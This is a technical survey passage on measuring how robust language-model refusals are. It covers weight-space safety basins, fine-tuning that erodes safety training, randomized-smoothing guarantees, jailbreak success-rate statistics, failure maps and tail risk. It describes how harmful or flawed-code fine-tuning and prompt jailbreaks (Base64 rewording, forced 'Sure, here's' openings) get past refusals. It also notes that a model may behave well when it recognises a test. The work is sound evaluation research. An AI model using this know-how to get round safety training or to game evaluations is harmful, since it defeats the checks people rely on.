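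Bach and colleagues measured VISAGE more carefully, with 100 random directions. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 78.5 and LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 67.7. A higher score should mean more resistance to fine-tuning, but after training on 3,000 random Dolly examples, Qwen complied with 12.7% of harmful requests and LLaMA with 9.8%. When they trained the models on four tasks in a row, average compliance was 36.7% for Qwen and 44.2% for LLaMA, which fits the scores. They also set the range of $\alpha$ separately for each model, so the two scores may not be comparable. They state that VISAGE correlates with resistance to fine-tuning attacks, but give no figures for the correlation.

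Comparisons within one model are more encouraging. In the same experiment, fine-tuning raised Qwen's compliance by 10.6 points and lowered its VISAGE score by 21.5. If the damage had been the same at every distance, the score would have fallen by only about 10.6, so fine-tuning weakened refusals more away from the centre than at it. The same holds for all six fine-tuned models in that comparison, which means VISAGE measures something that the compliance rate alone does not.

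It is still unclear whether this extra information is useful. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 7B with three methods meant to preserve or restore refusals.

| Method | Compliance | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
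| Curvature-aware restoration | 1.5% | 56.1 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps differ. SaLoRA brought compliance almost as low as the restoration method did, yet its VISAGE score is much closer to Vaccine's. If VISAGE predicts fragility, the SaLoRA model should stop refusing much sooner than the restored model in another round of fine-tuning. The study does not test this, though it would be a good test because the two models start with nearly equal compliance.

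### Wide in one direction, narrow in another

A score based on random directions may predict the effects of fine-tuning poorly because fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes that refusals depend strongly on only a few directions in weight space. If $k$ of the $n$ directions are sensitive, on average only $k/n$ of a random change's squared length lies along them. With a thousand sensitive directions among seven billion, that is one part in seven million, so random noise barely moves the weights along those directions. The paper cites a pruning study consistent with this assumption, in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its refusals, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

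One might expect harmless fine-tuning to miss the sensitive directions as well. Springer and colleagues argue that it misses them only at first. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned model and $H$ the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $Hg$ may have one. The weights then drift into those directions in proportion to $t^2$. Near a point where alignment is optimal, the damage is proportional to the square of the drift, so it grows as $t^4$. Training for twice as long then does sixteen times the damage, which could look like a sudden collapse even though the growth is smooth.

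The fourth-power law holds only early in training, and only if curvature bends the training path toward the directions where the model is most sensitive. The main experiments test other parts of the theory. On two small models, Springer and colleagues found that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and they measured how far each fine-tuning update reached into them. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was higher for most of the datasets that damaged refusals than for harmless ones, but the pattern did not hold with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The overlap depends on the training data, which VISAGE leaves out by design.

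Maps along chosen directions also show a narrower basin. *LoX* (2025) plots compliance for an aligned LLaMA-2-7B in a plane containing the direction of its safety training and the average direction of later fine-tuning. The model sits in a narrow valley in this plane, and training on harmless data can move it out.

Yang and colleagues measured the difference in width. They got an alignment direction by subtracting a model's weights before alignment from its weights after, and a harmful direction by training on harmful data. They then moved the model's weights along each direction and recorded the greatest distance at which the model stayed safe, as a fraction of the length of its weight vector.

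| Model | Safe distance, alignment direction | Safe distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They infer that safety declines quickly in directions at right angles to the alignment direction, but this can be true of only a small subset of them, including those that harmful training takes. A random direction in so many dimensions is also nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate large random changes.

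Their fine-tuning method nevertheless gives some causal evidence that direction matters. It penalises any part of an update that departs from the alignment direction. In the news classification experiment, the penalty cut Llama 2's unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% without hurting its accuracy on the task. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead brought no such improvement.

Llama-2 reaches the edge of the safety basin when its weights move about 1% of their length in the harmful direction. On the random line where Peng and colleagues sampled its answers, it still produced a refusal at 25% on one side. Yang and colleagues got the harmful direction from ordinary training and did not search for the smallest perturbation that flips the model, so 1% is only an upper limit on the size of that perturbation.

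## From random changes to the worst change: what a noise test can guarantee

Random noise and harmful training affect a model's refusals very differently, even when they move its weights the same distance. Chen and colleagues compared random directions, fine-tuning directions and the worst direction they could find. They also used a theorem from image recognition to calculate, from a test with random noise, a limit on the damage any change could do. But the limit is only useful for extremely small changes, and it applies to an average over noisy copies of the model, not to the model itself.

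### Three curves

Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the harmful requests from AdvBench. For the random curve, they added an independent, normally distributed number to every weight. The *noise scale* is the standard deviation of these numbers. Qwen's coding score was 0.88 without noise and still 0.86 at a noise scale of 0.002, but fell to 0.54 at 0.0045 and to zero at 0.006. Larger Qwen models have wider basins. The half-billion-weight version barely has one, and the basin of the 32-billion version is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion version.

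The floor of the basin looks flat partly because of how answers are scored. Chen and colleagues got a smooth curve when they used benchmarks based on the probabilities a model assigns to answers, instead of marking its written answers right or wrong. Even a little noise shifts these probabilities, but a right-or-wrong score stays the same until an answer changes.

An optimiser searched for the worst direction by making the change as damaging as possible while keeping it the same length as a random one. For every model and ability, the score fell to its lowest level at the smallest step plotted.

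Fine-tuning directions lie between these extremes, and their position depends on the training data. Safety held up about as well along the line from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official later version, as it did along a random line. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides. Only safety collapsed quickly along the direction of harmful training.

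Another comparison used two sets of programming examples, one with secure code and one with hidden security flaws. Earlier research had found that models trained on the flawed code also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Qwen's safety basin was much narrower along the flawed-code direction than along the secure-code direction, while its general knowledge held up equally well along both. This fits the earlier finding but doesn't explain why training on flawed code leads to harmful answers.

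### How many directions are safe

Chen and colleagues plotted only one random direction per model, so they ran a separate test to see how typical it was. They drew 100,000 random changes and counted how many left the safety score unchanged. They then calculated the lowest true share that could plausibly have produced that count. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of directions keep Qwen2.5-7B's refusals intact at a noise scale of 0.01, and more than 65% do at 0.02.

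These noise scales may be wrong. An appendix describes the same test with scales of up to 0.003, and Qwen's coding score was already zero at 0.006. The paper also reports a related result, that at least 90% of the noisy model's answers are safe, but gives its noise scale as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another.

Even with the right scale, the test gives no information about the worst direction unless we can link the average case to the worst case.

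### Why an average cannot change quickly

*Randomized smoothing* uses a classifier's behaviour under random changes to guarantee its behaviour under the worst change of a limited size. Researchers developed it to protect image classifiers, because an attacker can often change an image's label by altering the image too slightly for anyone to notice. To prevent this, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, the system labelled 49% of the test images correctly with a guarantee that no change shorter than 0.5 would alter the label. A change of length 1 could alter a single pixel by its full range, or a thousand pixels by about 3% of their range each.

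Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to weights. Let $F(\theta)$ be the share of harmful requests that a model with weights $\theta$ handles safely. This share can jump when a tiny change to the weights flips an answer. Now add noise $\varepsilon$ of scale $s$ to the weights and average over all possible draws:

$$\bar F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta+\varepsilon)\right].$$

The average $\bar F$ cannot jump, because moving $\theta$ a little moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a little, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that the slope of the average depends on how the bell curve changes, not on how $F$ changes. Therefore, however jagged $F$ is, moving the weights by one noise scale can change $\bar F$ by at most about 40 percentage points.

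A sharper version uses $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$, and its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$. For any change $\delta$ to the weights,

$$\bar F(\theta+\delta) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar F(\theta)\big) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{s}\right).$$

To see why, suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies is safe, and imagine an opponent who may decide which weights are unsafe. The opponent's budget is fixed, because the unsafe weights must make up exactly $1-p$ of the old cloud. To do the most damage after the move, the opponent should choose the weights that become most likely relative to before. For a copy at $\theta+x$, its likelihood in the new cloud divided by its likelihood in the old one is

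$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot x}{s^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far the copy lies in the direction of $\delta$. The opponent's best choice is therefore a flat wall at right angles to $\delta$, with everything beyond it unsafe. For the budget to come out right, the wall must stand $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ noise scales from the old centre. The move brings the centre $\|\delta\|/s$ noise scales closer to the wall, and applying $\Phi$ to the remaining distance gives the share that is still safe.

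Cohen and colleagues also prove that this bound is the best possible given only $p$, because the weights might really have such a wall.

### A guarantee for the noisy model

The theorem limits how much $\bar F$ can fall, but not how much $F$ can fall at a single point. A model could comply with every harmful request at exactly the weights $\theta+\delta$ and be safe everywhere around them, and $\bar F$ would hardly change. This is not a problem for an image classifier whose owner controls the voting, because users only see the smoothed output. Chen and colleagues similarly propose adding fresh noise to the weights before using the model. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could do this after each customer's training. But someone who downloads the weights and trains the model to be harmful has no reason to add noise afterwards.

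Chen and colleagues argue that a single noisy copy is about as good as the average, and in their experience it usually is. But the theorem they cite assumes a limit on how quickly $F$ itself changes, and a score that jumps when an answer flips has no such limit.

A guarantee of stability also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate for a classifier gives only a distance within which the label stays the same, whether or not the label is right. A classifier that returns the same label for everything would get a certificate for every input. Likewise, if a model already complies with a harmful request, a certificate for that request would guarantee that it keeps complying within the certified distance.

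### 260 against 0.004

Noise of scale $s$ changes each of the $n$ weights by about $s$, so the squared length of the whole change is about $ns^2$ and its length is about $s\sqrt n$. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, whose square root is about 87,000, so a typical random change at a noise scale of 0.003 has length about 260. Chen and colleagues list 251, which corresponds to a round seven billion weights.

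Chen and colleagues report that at this noise scale, at least 90% of the noisy model's answers to AdvBench are safe. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, the bound becomes $\Phi(1.28 - \|\delta\|/0.003)$. It guarantees 83% safety after the worst change of length 0.001 and 61% after the worst change of length 0.003. The guarantee falls to 50% at a length of about 0.004. They give 0.01 as the radius of the guaranteed region, but the bound guarantees only 2% safety at that length.

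The model thus tolerates most random changes that are nearly 70,000 times longer than the worst change the guarantee covers. In general, the ratio of these lengths is

$$\frac{s\sqrt n}{s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)} = \frac{\sqrt n}{\Phi^{-1}(p)}.$$

The noise scale cancels, so the ratio is the same whichever of the paper's noise scales is right. It grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it would be ten times as large for a model with a hundred times as many weights. In the ring of oscillators, the ratio of the distance to most of a basin's volume to the basin's inscribed radius grows at the same rate.

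More testing hardly narrows the gap. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a distance of four noise scales takes about 100,000 draws with no failures. For Qwen, that distance would be 0.012, still more than 20,000 times shorter than a typical random change. Certifying eight noise scales would take about $10^{16}$ draws.

A different kind of noise wouldn't help much either. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a proof that, for every continuous noise distribution symmetric about zero, the certified radius is less than $5/\sqrt n$ times the radius of a ball that holds about a share $p$ of the noise. For Qwen, $5/\sqrt n$ is about 1/17,000. Other measures of length can make matters worse. Kumar, Levine and colleagues prove in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that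 if the size of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, the certifiable radius itself shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for a broad class of noise distributions.

Chen and colleagues also measured how far actual training moves the weights.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length | Multiple of the 50% radius |
|---|---|---|
| Training on harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 | 18 |
| Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | 65 |
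| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 820 |
| Difference from the base model | 26 | 6,800 |
| Difference from Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 | 40,000 |
| Typical random change, noise scale 0.003 | 260 | 68,000 |

None of these changes falls within the guarantee. Chen and colleagues say that all common fine-tuning stays within the basin because it moves the weights less than 251, but their own list includes a mathematics version of Qwen that moved 359 when DeepSeek trained it on answers from DeepSeek's model. More importantly, a short distance doesn't make a change safe. Harmful training is the shortest change in the table. All the training that turned the base model into an assistant, including its safety training, moved the weights by only 26. Reversing that change would undo the safety training completely, even though it is only a tenth as long as a typical random change.

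The table also suggests that the bound, though tiny, may not be far from the true value. The curve for the worst direction can't be used to check this, because it already reaches its lowest value at the first step. But if harmful training had destroyed the model's refusals by a distance of 0.071, as the description of the experiment implies, then the smallest flipping perturbation is at most 18 times the 50% radius. The comparison is loose, because the harmful training changed the original model, while the bound applies to the noisy average.

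### Failures near every noisy copy

Smoothing shows that if the failure rate under noise is low, the average over noisy copies stays safe for some distance. Conversely, if the failure rate is above zero, most noisy copies are close to a failure. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) derives this converse from the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*.

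The familiar isoperimetric inequality says that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible fence. Equivalently, if one adds a thin border around a shape, a disc gains the least area. When one measures sets by their probability under a bell-shaped cloud instead of by area, the shape that gains the least is everything on one side of a flat wall. Suppose a share $\mu$ of noisy copies fails. Then the share of copies within a distance $r$ of a failure is at least

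$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{r}{s}\right).$$

This reaches one half when $r = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so the median noisy copy is no farther than that from a failure.

| Share of noisy copies that fail | Median distance to a failure, at most |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 noise scales |
| One in a thousand | 3.09 noise scales |
| One in a million | 4.75 noise scales |
| One in a billion | 6.00 noise scales |

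If one in a million noisy copies of Qwen failed at a noise scale of 0.003, half of the noisy copies would lie within about 0.014 of a failure, even though each is about 260 from the original. If one in a billion failed instead, that limit would rise only to 0.018.

This is consistent with the smoothing bound, which applies when every copy gets the same change. At a failure rate of one in a million, any such change shorter than 4.75 noise scales leaves at least half of the copies safe. In the isoperimetric result, an attacker can choose a different change for each copy. One change works for all of them only if the edge is flat.

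The inequality concerns the noisy copies, and the original model at the centre could be much farther from any failure. Suppose Qwen were safe inside a ball around its original weights and unsafe everywhere outside. In so many dimensions, nearly all random changes have almost the same length. At this noise scale, the standard deviation of that length is only about 0.002. If the ball's radius were 0.01 larger than the typical length, the ball would contain all but one in a million noisy copies. Most copies would lie about 0.01 from the edge, but the original would be 260 away. The basins of the oscillator ring show a similar contrast.

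For image classifiers, Ford and colleagues tested whether the clean image is also close to failures. If the boundary of the error region were flat, the clean image would lie $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from it, where $s$ is the noise scale and $\mu$ is the error rate under noise. For most images this prediction was about right. In one example, a classifier mistook a photo of a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies at a noise scale of 0.08. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, so a distance estimated from the rate of one type of error can be too large for another type.

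The prediction can also fail altogether. On handwritten digits, training against small attacks made a classifier more robust to those attacks, but its accuracy under noise was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the flat-wall prediction holds for the weights of language models.

Later papers disagree about how much of the vulnerability of image classifiers such inequalities explain. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the limits that this kind of geometry puts on robustness for real images, and concluded that geometry isn't the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) aimed to make such estimates more accurate. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), that work strengthened the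 earlier conclusion, and geometry accounts for only a small part of the vulnerability. By contrast, *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) finds that for some problems every classifier must have errors close to ordinary data, even if it makes no mistakes on the data itself.

These objections concern natural images, whose distribution nobody knows exactly. They don't weaken the result for noisy copies of a model's weights, because the tester chooses that distribution to be exactly Gaussian.

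Noise tests can also expose ineffective defences, and this use doesn't depend on these distances. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had seemed to stop attacks but had only prevented the attackers' optimisers from finding the errors. None of them improved accuracy under random noise, which a noise test could have shown because it doesn't depend on an optimiser.

### Training for a wider basin

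The smoothing bound gets stronger in proportion to the noise scale a model tolerates, so Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin during training. At each step, their method, GO, adds random noise to the weights, calculates an update that would improve the noisy model, and applies it to the original weights. They used GO to train a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights and compared it with three other methods. AdamW is a standard optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains against an approximation of the worst small change to the weights, and continuous dropout multiplies the network's internal signals by random factors.

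The table shows each model's prediction error on its original type of text. Lower is better, and a model that guessed at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would score about 10.8.

| Method | No change | Random noise, scale 0.035 | Fine-tuned on web text | Fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 | 8.07 |
| Continuous dropout, weak | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.72 |
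| SAM, strong | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.55 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 | 5.18 |

GO widened the basin considerably and lowered accuracy only slightly, and its model also forgot the least at the fine-tuning distances shown here. Continuous dropout is a clear counterexample to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that resistance to noise translates directly into resistance to fine-tuning. It made the model much more resistant to noise than AdamW did, but the model forgot more than AdamW's when they fine-tuned it on web text or code.

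They also argue that damage from random noise is an upper limit on damage from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve a model. Their results contradict this if one compares changes of equal length. The fine-tuned models in the table had moved a hundredth as far as the noisy ones, yet all had higher error. Resistance to noise may still help, but one can't use a noise curve to estimate the damage from fine-tuning.

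The experiment also measured text prediction in a small model that had no safety training. It is not known whether the method would widen a safety basin in a model sixty times larger. To keep the guarantee above 50% for the harmful training run that moved Qwen by 0.071, the model would have to be 90% safe at a noise scale of about 0.055, which is about 18 times the current one. For the longer Alpaca run, the noise scale would have to be about 800 times the current one.

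It isn't clear that ordinary training widens basins either. Chen and colleagues saw the basin of their small model grow throughout training and suggest that training for longer than usual might make models more robust. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found the opposite. They trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added noise of a fixed size, which did more damage to the models trained for longer. A model with a billion weights also performed worse after fine-tuning if its developers had first trained it on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion.

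The difference may come from the length of training. Chen and colleagues describe a run of about 160 tokens per weight, while Springer, Goyal and colleagues focus on a 30-million-weight model trained on between about 130 and 4,300 tokens per weight. Llama-3-8B was trained on nearly 1,900, so the longer runs are probably the better guide to models that people use.

### From weights to prompts

Most jailbreaks change the prompt and leave the weights alone. Chen and colleagues try to cover them with the same bound by using a model's first layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Replacing one token with another changes the numbers that enter the next layer. One could produce the same numbers by keeping the token and editing its embedding, which is a change to the weights. If $w_i$ and $w_i'$ are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, then $k$ replacements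 correspond to a weight change of length

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|w_i-w_i'\|^2}.$$

This length takes the place of $\|\delta\|$ in the smoothing bound.

Chen and colleagues call this analysis heuristic, and it covers very little. They acknowledge that only a small fraction of token replacements are harmless in the sense that the two embeddings are nearly identical, as with "hi" with and without a space in front, or certain punctuation marks. For Qwen, the guarantee stays above 50% only if the replacements together amount to less than about 0.004. The analysis also excludes attacks that change the number of tokens or use odd capitalisation to split words differently, so it can't cover a request rewritten in Base64 or an added instruction to begin with "Sure, here's". Even a simple replacement is equivalent to editing an embedding only if every occurrence of the token changes, because the edit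 affects the token wherever it appears. The guarantee also applies only to a model with noisy weights.

Gaussian noise isn't well defined for the prompt itself because tokens come from a fixed list, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, instead changes characters at random in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a certificate for SmoothLLM against attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, changing $k$ or more characters of that string disables the attack.

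The developer has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks, so the certificate is only reliable if future attacks are equally fragile. Strings that an optimiser has tuned character by character may well be that fragile, but a request that persuades the model in ordinary English probably isn't, since it would still be readable with a few typos.

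## Jailbreak counts, failure maps and forecasts of the worst prompt

No useful certificate covers ordinary rewordings of a request, so developers still measure a model's robustness to prompts by testing it. They usually report an attack success rate. Two newer approaches use more information. One maps which kinds of prompt lead to harmful answers, and the other measures how often the model fails on each prompt and forecasts how bad the worst of many prompts will be.

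### What determines a count

An attack success rate depends on the requests, the judge, the number of tries and how hard someone searches for failures. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and estimate it accurately. They show that several published comparisons fail one of these conditions.

Some of the requests used to test jailbreaks are not harmful. One large comparison used 160 requests that its authors considered violations of AI companies' policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. The list included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about politics. A high jailbreak success rate on such a list does not show that a model is unsafe.

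The number of tries matters even more. The published attack that drew 392 answers per request had a reported success rate of 89%, against 31% for a rival that got one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of the 160 requests 50 times, unaltered, with its answers set to be more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, with about 50 tries per request, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% against this model, and most of the others reached less than 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but many of the attacks apparently did worse than repeating the unaltered request.

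A success rate is a lower bound on vulnerability only if the judge is accurate, but judges make mistakes, and not equally often for every model. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of a model's answers is really harmful, and the judge catches a share $t$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The measured rate will then be, on average,

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. For one model, the judge flags 90% of compliant answers ($t$) and 30% of the others ($f$), so the measured compliance rate is 60%. For the other model, $t$ is 76% and $f$ is 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The models look 14 points apart although they are equally safe.

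*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with people. It collected answers from four open models under five attacks, and people rated 6,642 of those that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, although its text prints 78% beside that number. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four other judges agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. The judges would do better on a typical set of answers, because the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify.

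False alarms add up when an attacker tries many times. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a model that never complies will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 tries each. The success rate is then no longer a lower bound. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful), or counting a success only after the judge flags several answers to the same request.

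### How much a clean result is worth

If a test of $N$ trials finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below $3/N$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far such a result should shift someone's belief that a model is safe.

Suppose a developer claims to have halved a failure rate from $p$ to $p/2$. Dividing the probability of a clean result on $n$ prompts under the old rate by its probability under the new one gives

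$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

A clean result supports the claim more strongly when this ratio is smaller. The table shows the reciprocal, which is the factor by which a clean result shifts the odds toward the lower rate. The values are for a list of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench.

| Old failure rate $p$ | Shift in the odds, 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
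|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 46,000 |

A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about failures as rare as 1 in 10,000. Kaur also points out that a result with one failure can still favour the lower rate. If the old rate was 1%, one failure in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because we would expect about five failures at the old rate.

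Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with fewer tries, but only if their attacks work much better on unsafe models than on acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds provides no evidence when it fails. Both attacks succeed equally often against unsafe models, so that success rate alone doesn't determine how much evidence a failure provides.

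These calculations assume the trials are roughly independent. Five hundred versions of the same request provide less evidence than 500 distinct requests, and a model that recognises a test may behave well throughout it.

### A map of the worst prompts

A count also leaves out which kinds of prompt cause the failures. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) place prompts on a square map divided into 625 cells. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other measures how much authority it claims. A language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes.

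A search program sent 15,000 prompts to each of three models. For each cell, it kept only the prompt with the most harmful answer. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score became the prompt's score. Munshi and colleagues count a cell as dangerous if this score exceeds 0.5.

| Model | Cells filled | Dangerous cells | Share of filled cells | Mean score | Highest score |
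|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

OpenAI has released the weights of GPT-OSS-20B but offers GPT-5-Mini only as a service. Munshi and colleagues call the dangerous areas "behavioral attraction basins", but they are only regions of similar behaviour, like the safety basin in weight space.

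GPT-5-Mini's result depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Its mean score is 0.47, just below the threshold of 0.5, and no cell scores above 0.50, so most cells must score close to 0.50. With a threshold of 0.4, at least 70% of its filled cells would count as dangerous.

The scoring rule may explain this odd plateau. The listed settings give equal weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes and to a probability. If that probability is a judge's confidence in its own verdict, an answer that both judges call safe with 94% confidence would score 0.47 because the judges were sure it was harmless. The paper doesn't describe the rule in enough detail to settle this. But every search method tried on GPT-5-Mini, including random prompts, peaked at exactly 0.50, which is what a safe answer would score under this reading if both judges were fully confident.

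Each cell keeps only its worst prompt, so a cell where one prompt in a hundred fails looks the same as a cell where all of them do. The percentages therefore don't estimate the share of prompts a model handles safely, as basin stability would. They also depend on the search method. On GPT-OSS-20B, another method with the same budget filled 395 cells, of which 73 were dangerous, or 18.5% instead of 64.3%. A third method found no dangerous cells.

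Using filled cells as the denominator can hide a real improvement. Munshi and colleagues put a filter in front of Llama-3-8B that rewrote incoming prompts. The dangerous share of filled cells fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%, but the search filled far fewer cells, and the number of dangerous ones dropped from 370 to about 107. Their settings list a minimum score of 0.05 for filling an empty cell, so cells that yielded only harmless answers apparently stay empty and are left out of the denominator.

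They also argue that no continuous rewriting of prompts can remove a dangerous area without changing how the model treats safe prompts. Their bound on the harm score after rewriting is

$$0.5 - LK\,d,$$

where $d$ is the prompt's distance from the safe area, $L$ limits how fast the harm score changes with distance, and $K$ limits how much the rewriting stretches distances. They estimate $L$ at 6.75 and $K$ at 13 or more, so the bound is negative for any prompt farther than 0.006 from the safe area. Harm scores can't be negative, so finding no violations, as they did, is weak support for the argument.

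Maps from repeated runs can differ considerably. In a smaller experiment with five other models and 3,000 prompts per run, the search found an average of 146 dangerous cells for Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77 across three runs. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it found an average of 95, with a standard deviation of less than 2. The highest scores for the five models all lie between 0.97 and 1, so they hardly distinguish the models. The number of dangerous cells varies more from model to model, but for some models one run is not enough to measure it.

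### Two models with the same average

A failure map can show where failures occur, but not how often a given prompt causes one. Each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, and two models with the same average probability can differ greatly in how the risk is spread across prompts.

Suppose two models each give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, averaged over all the prompts in a test. In the first model, every prompt fails at this rate. In the second, 1% of prompts fail once in 100 tries and the rest never fail.

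| Tries per prompt | Prompts that have failed, even risk | Prompts that have failed, concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

The second model's worst prompt fails 100 times as often as any prompt does on the first model. If someone finds that prompt and shares it, others will need about 100 tries to get a harmful answer, compared with 10,000 on the first model. Yet after 1,000 tries per prompt, the first model looks almost ten times worse.

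If users send 10,000 different prompts once each, both models have a 63% chance of giving at least one harmful answer. The average failure rate is enough to predict this, but not to predict what a persistent attacker with one particular request can achieve, or how much damage one widely shared prompt can do. The second model's danger is a *tail risk*, meaning it depends on the worst few prompts rather than the average one.

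A single answer to each of 500 prompts wouldn't distinguish the two models, because each would finish without a failure about 95% of the time. With 1,000 answers per prompt, the first model would fail on about 48 prompts, mostly once each, while the second would fail on about five, around ten times each.

Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings that control randomness in individual models. At most settings, about 20% of single answers were harmful. But more randomness spread failures across more requests by raising many requests' failure probabilities from near zero to slightly higher, so a larger share of requests failed at least once in 49 tries.

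The number of tries per request can change which of two models looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. With random sampling turned off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With sampling on, Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but on more after 1,000 tries per request. After 10,000 tries, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 1% to 27%.

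Some of these failures are probably false alarms. The judge was the same fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT used in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where people found most of the answers it flagged to be harmless. One wrong flag in 10,000 answers is enough to count a request as failed.

### From a hundred tries to a thousand

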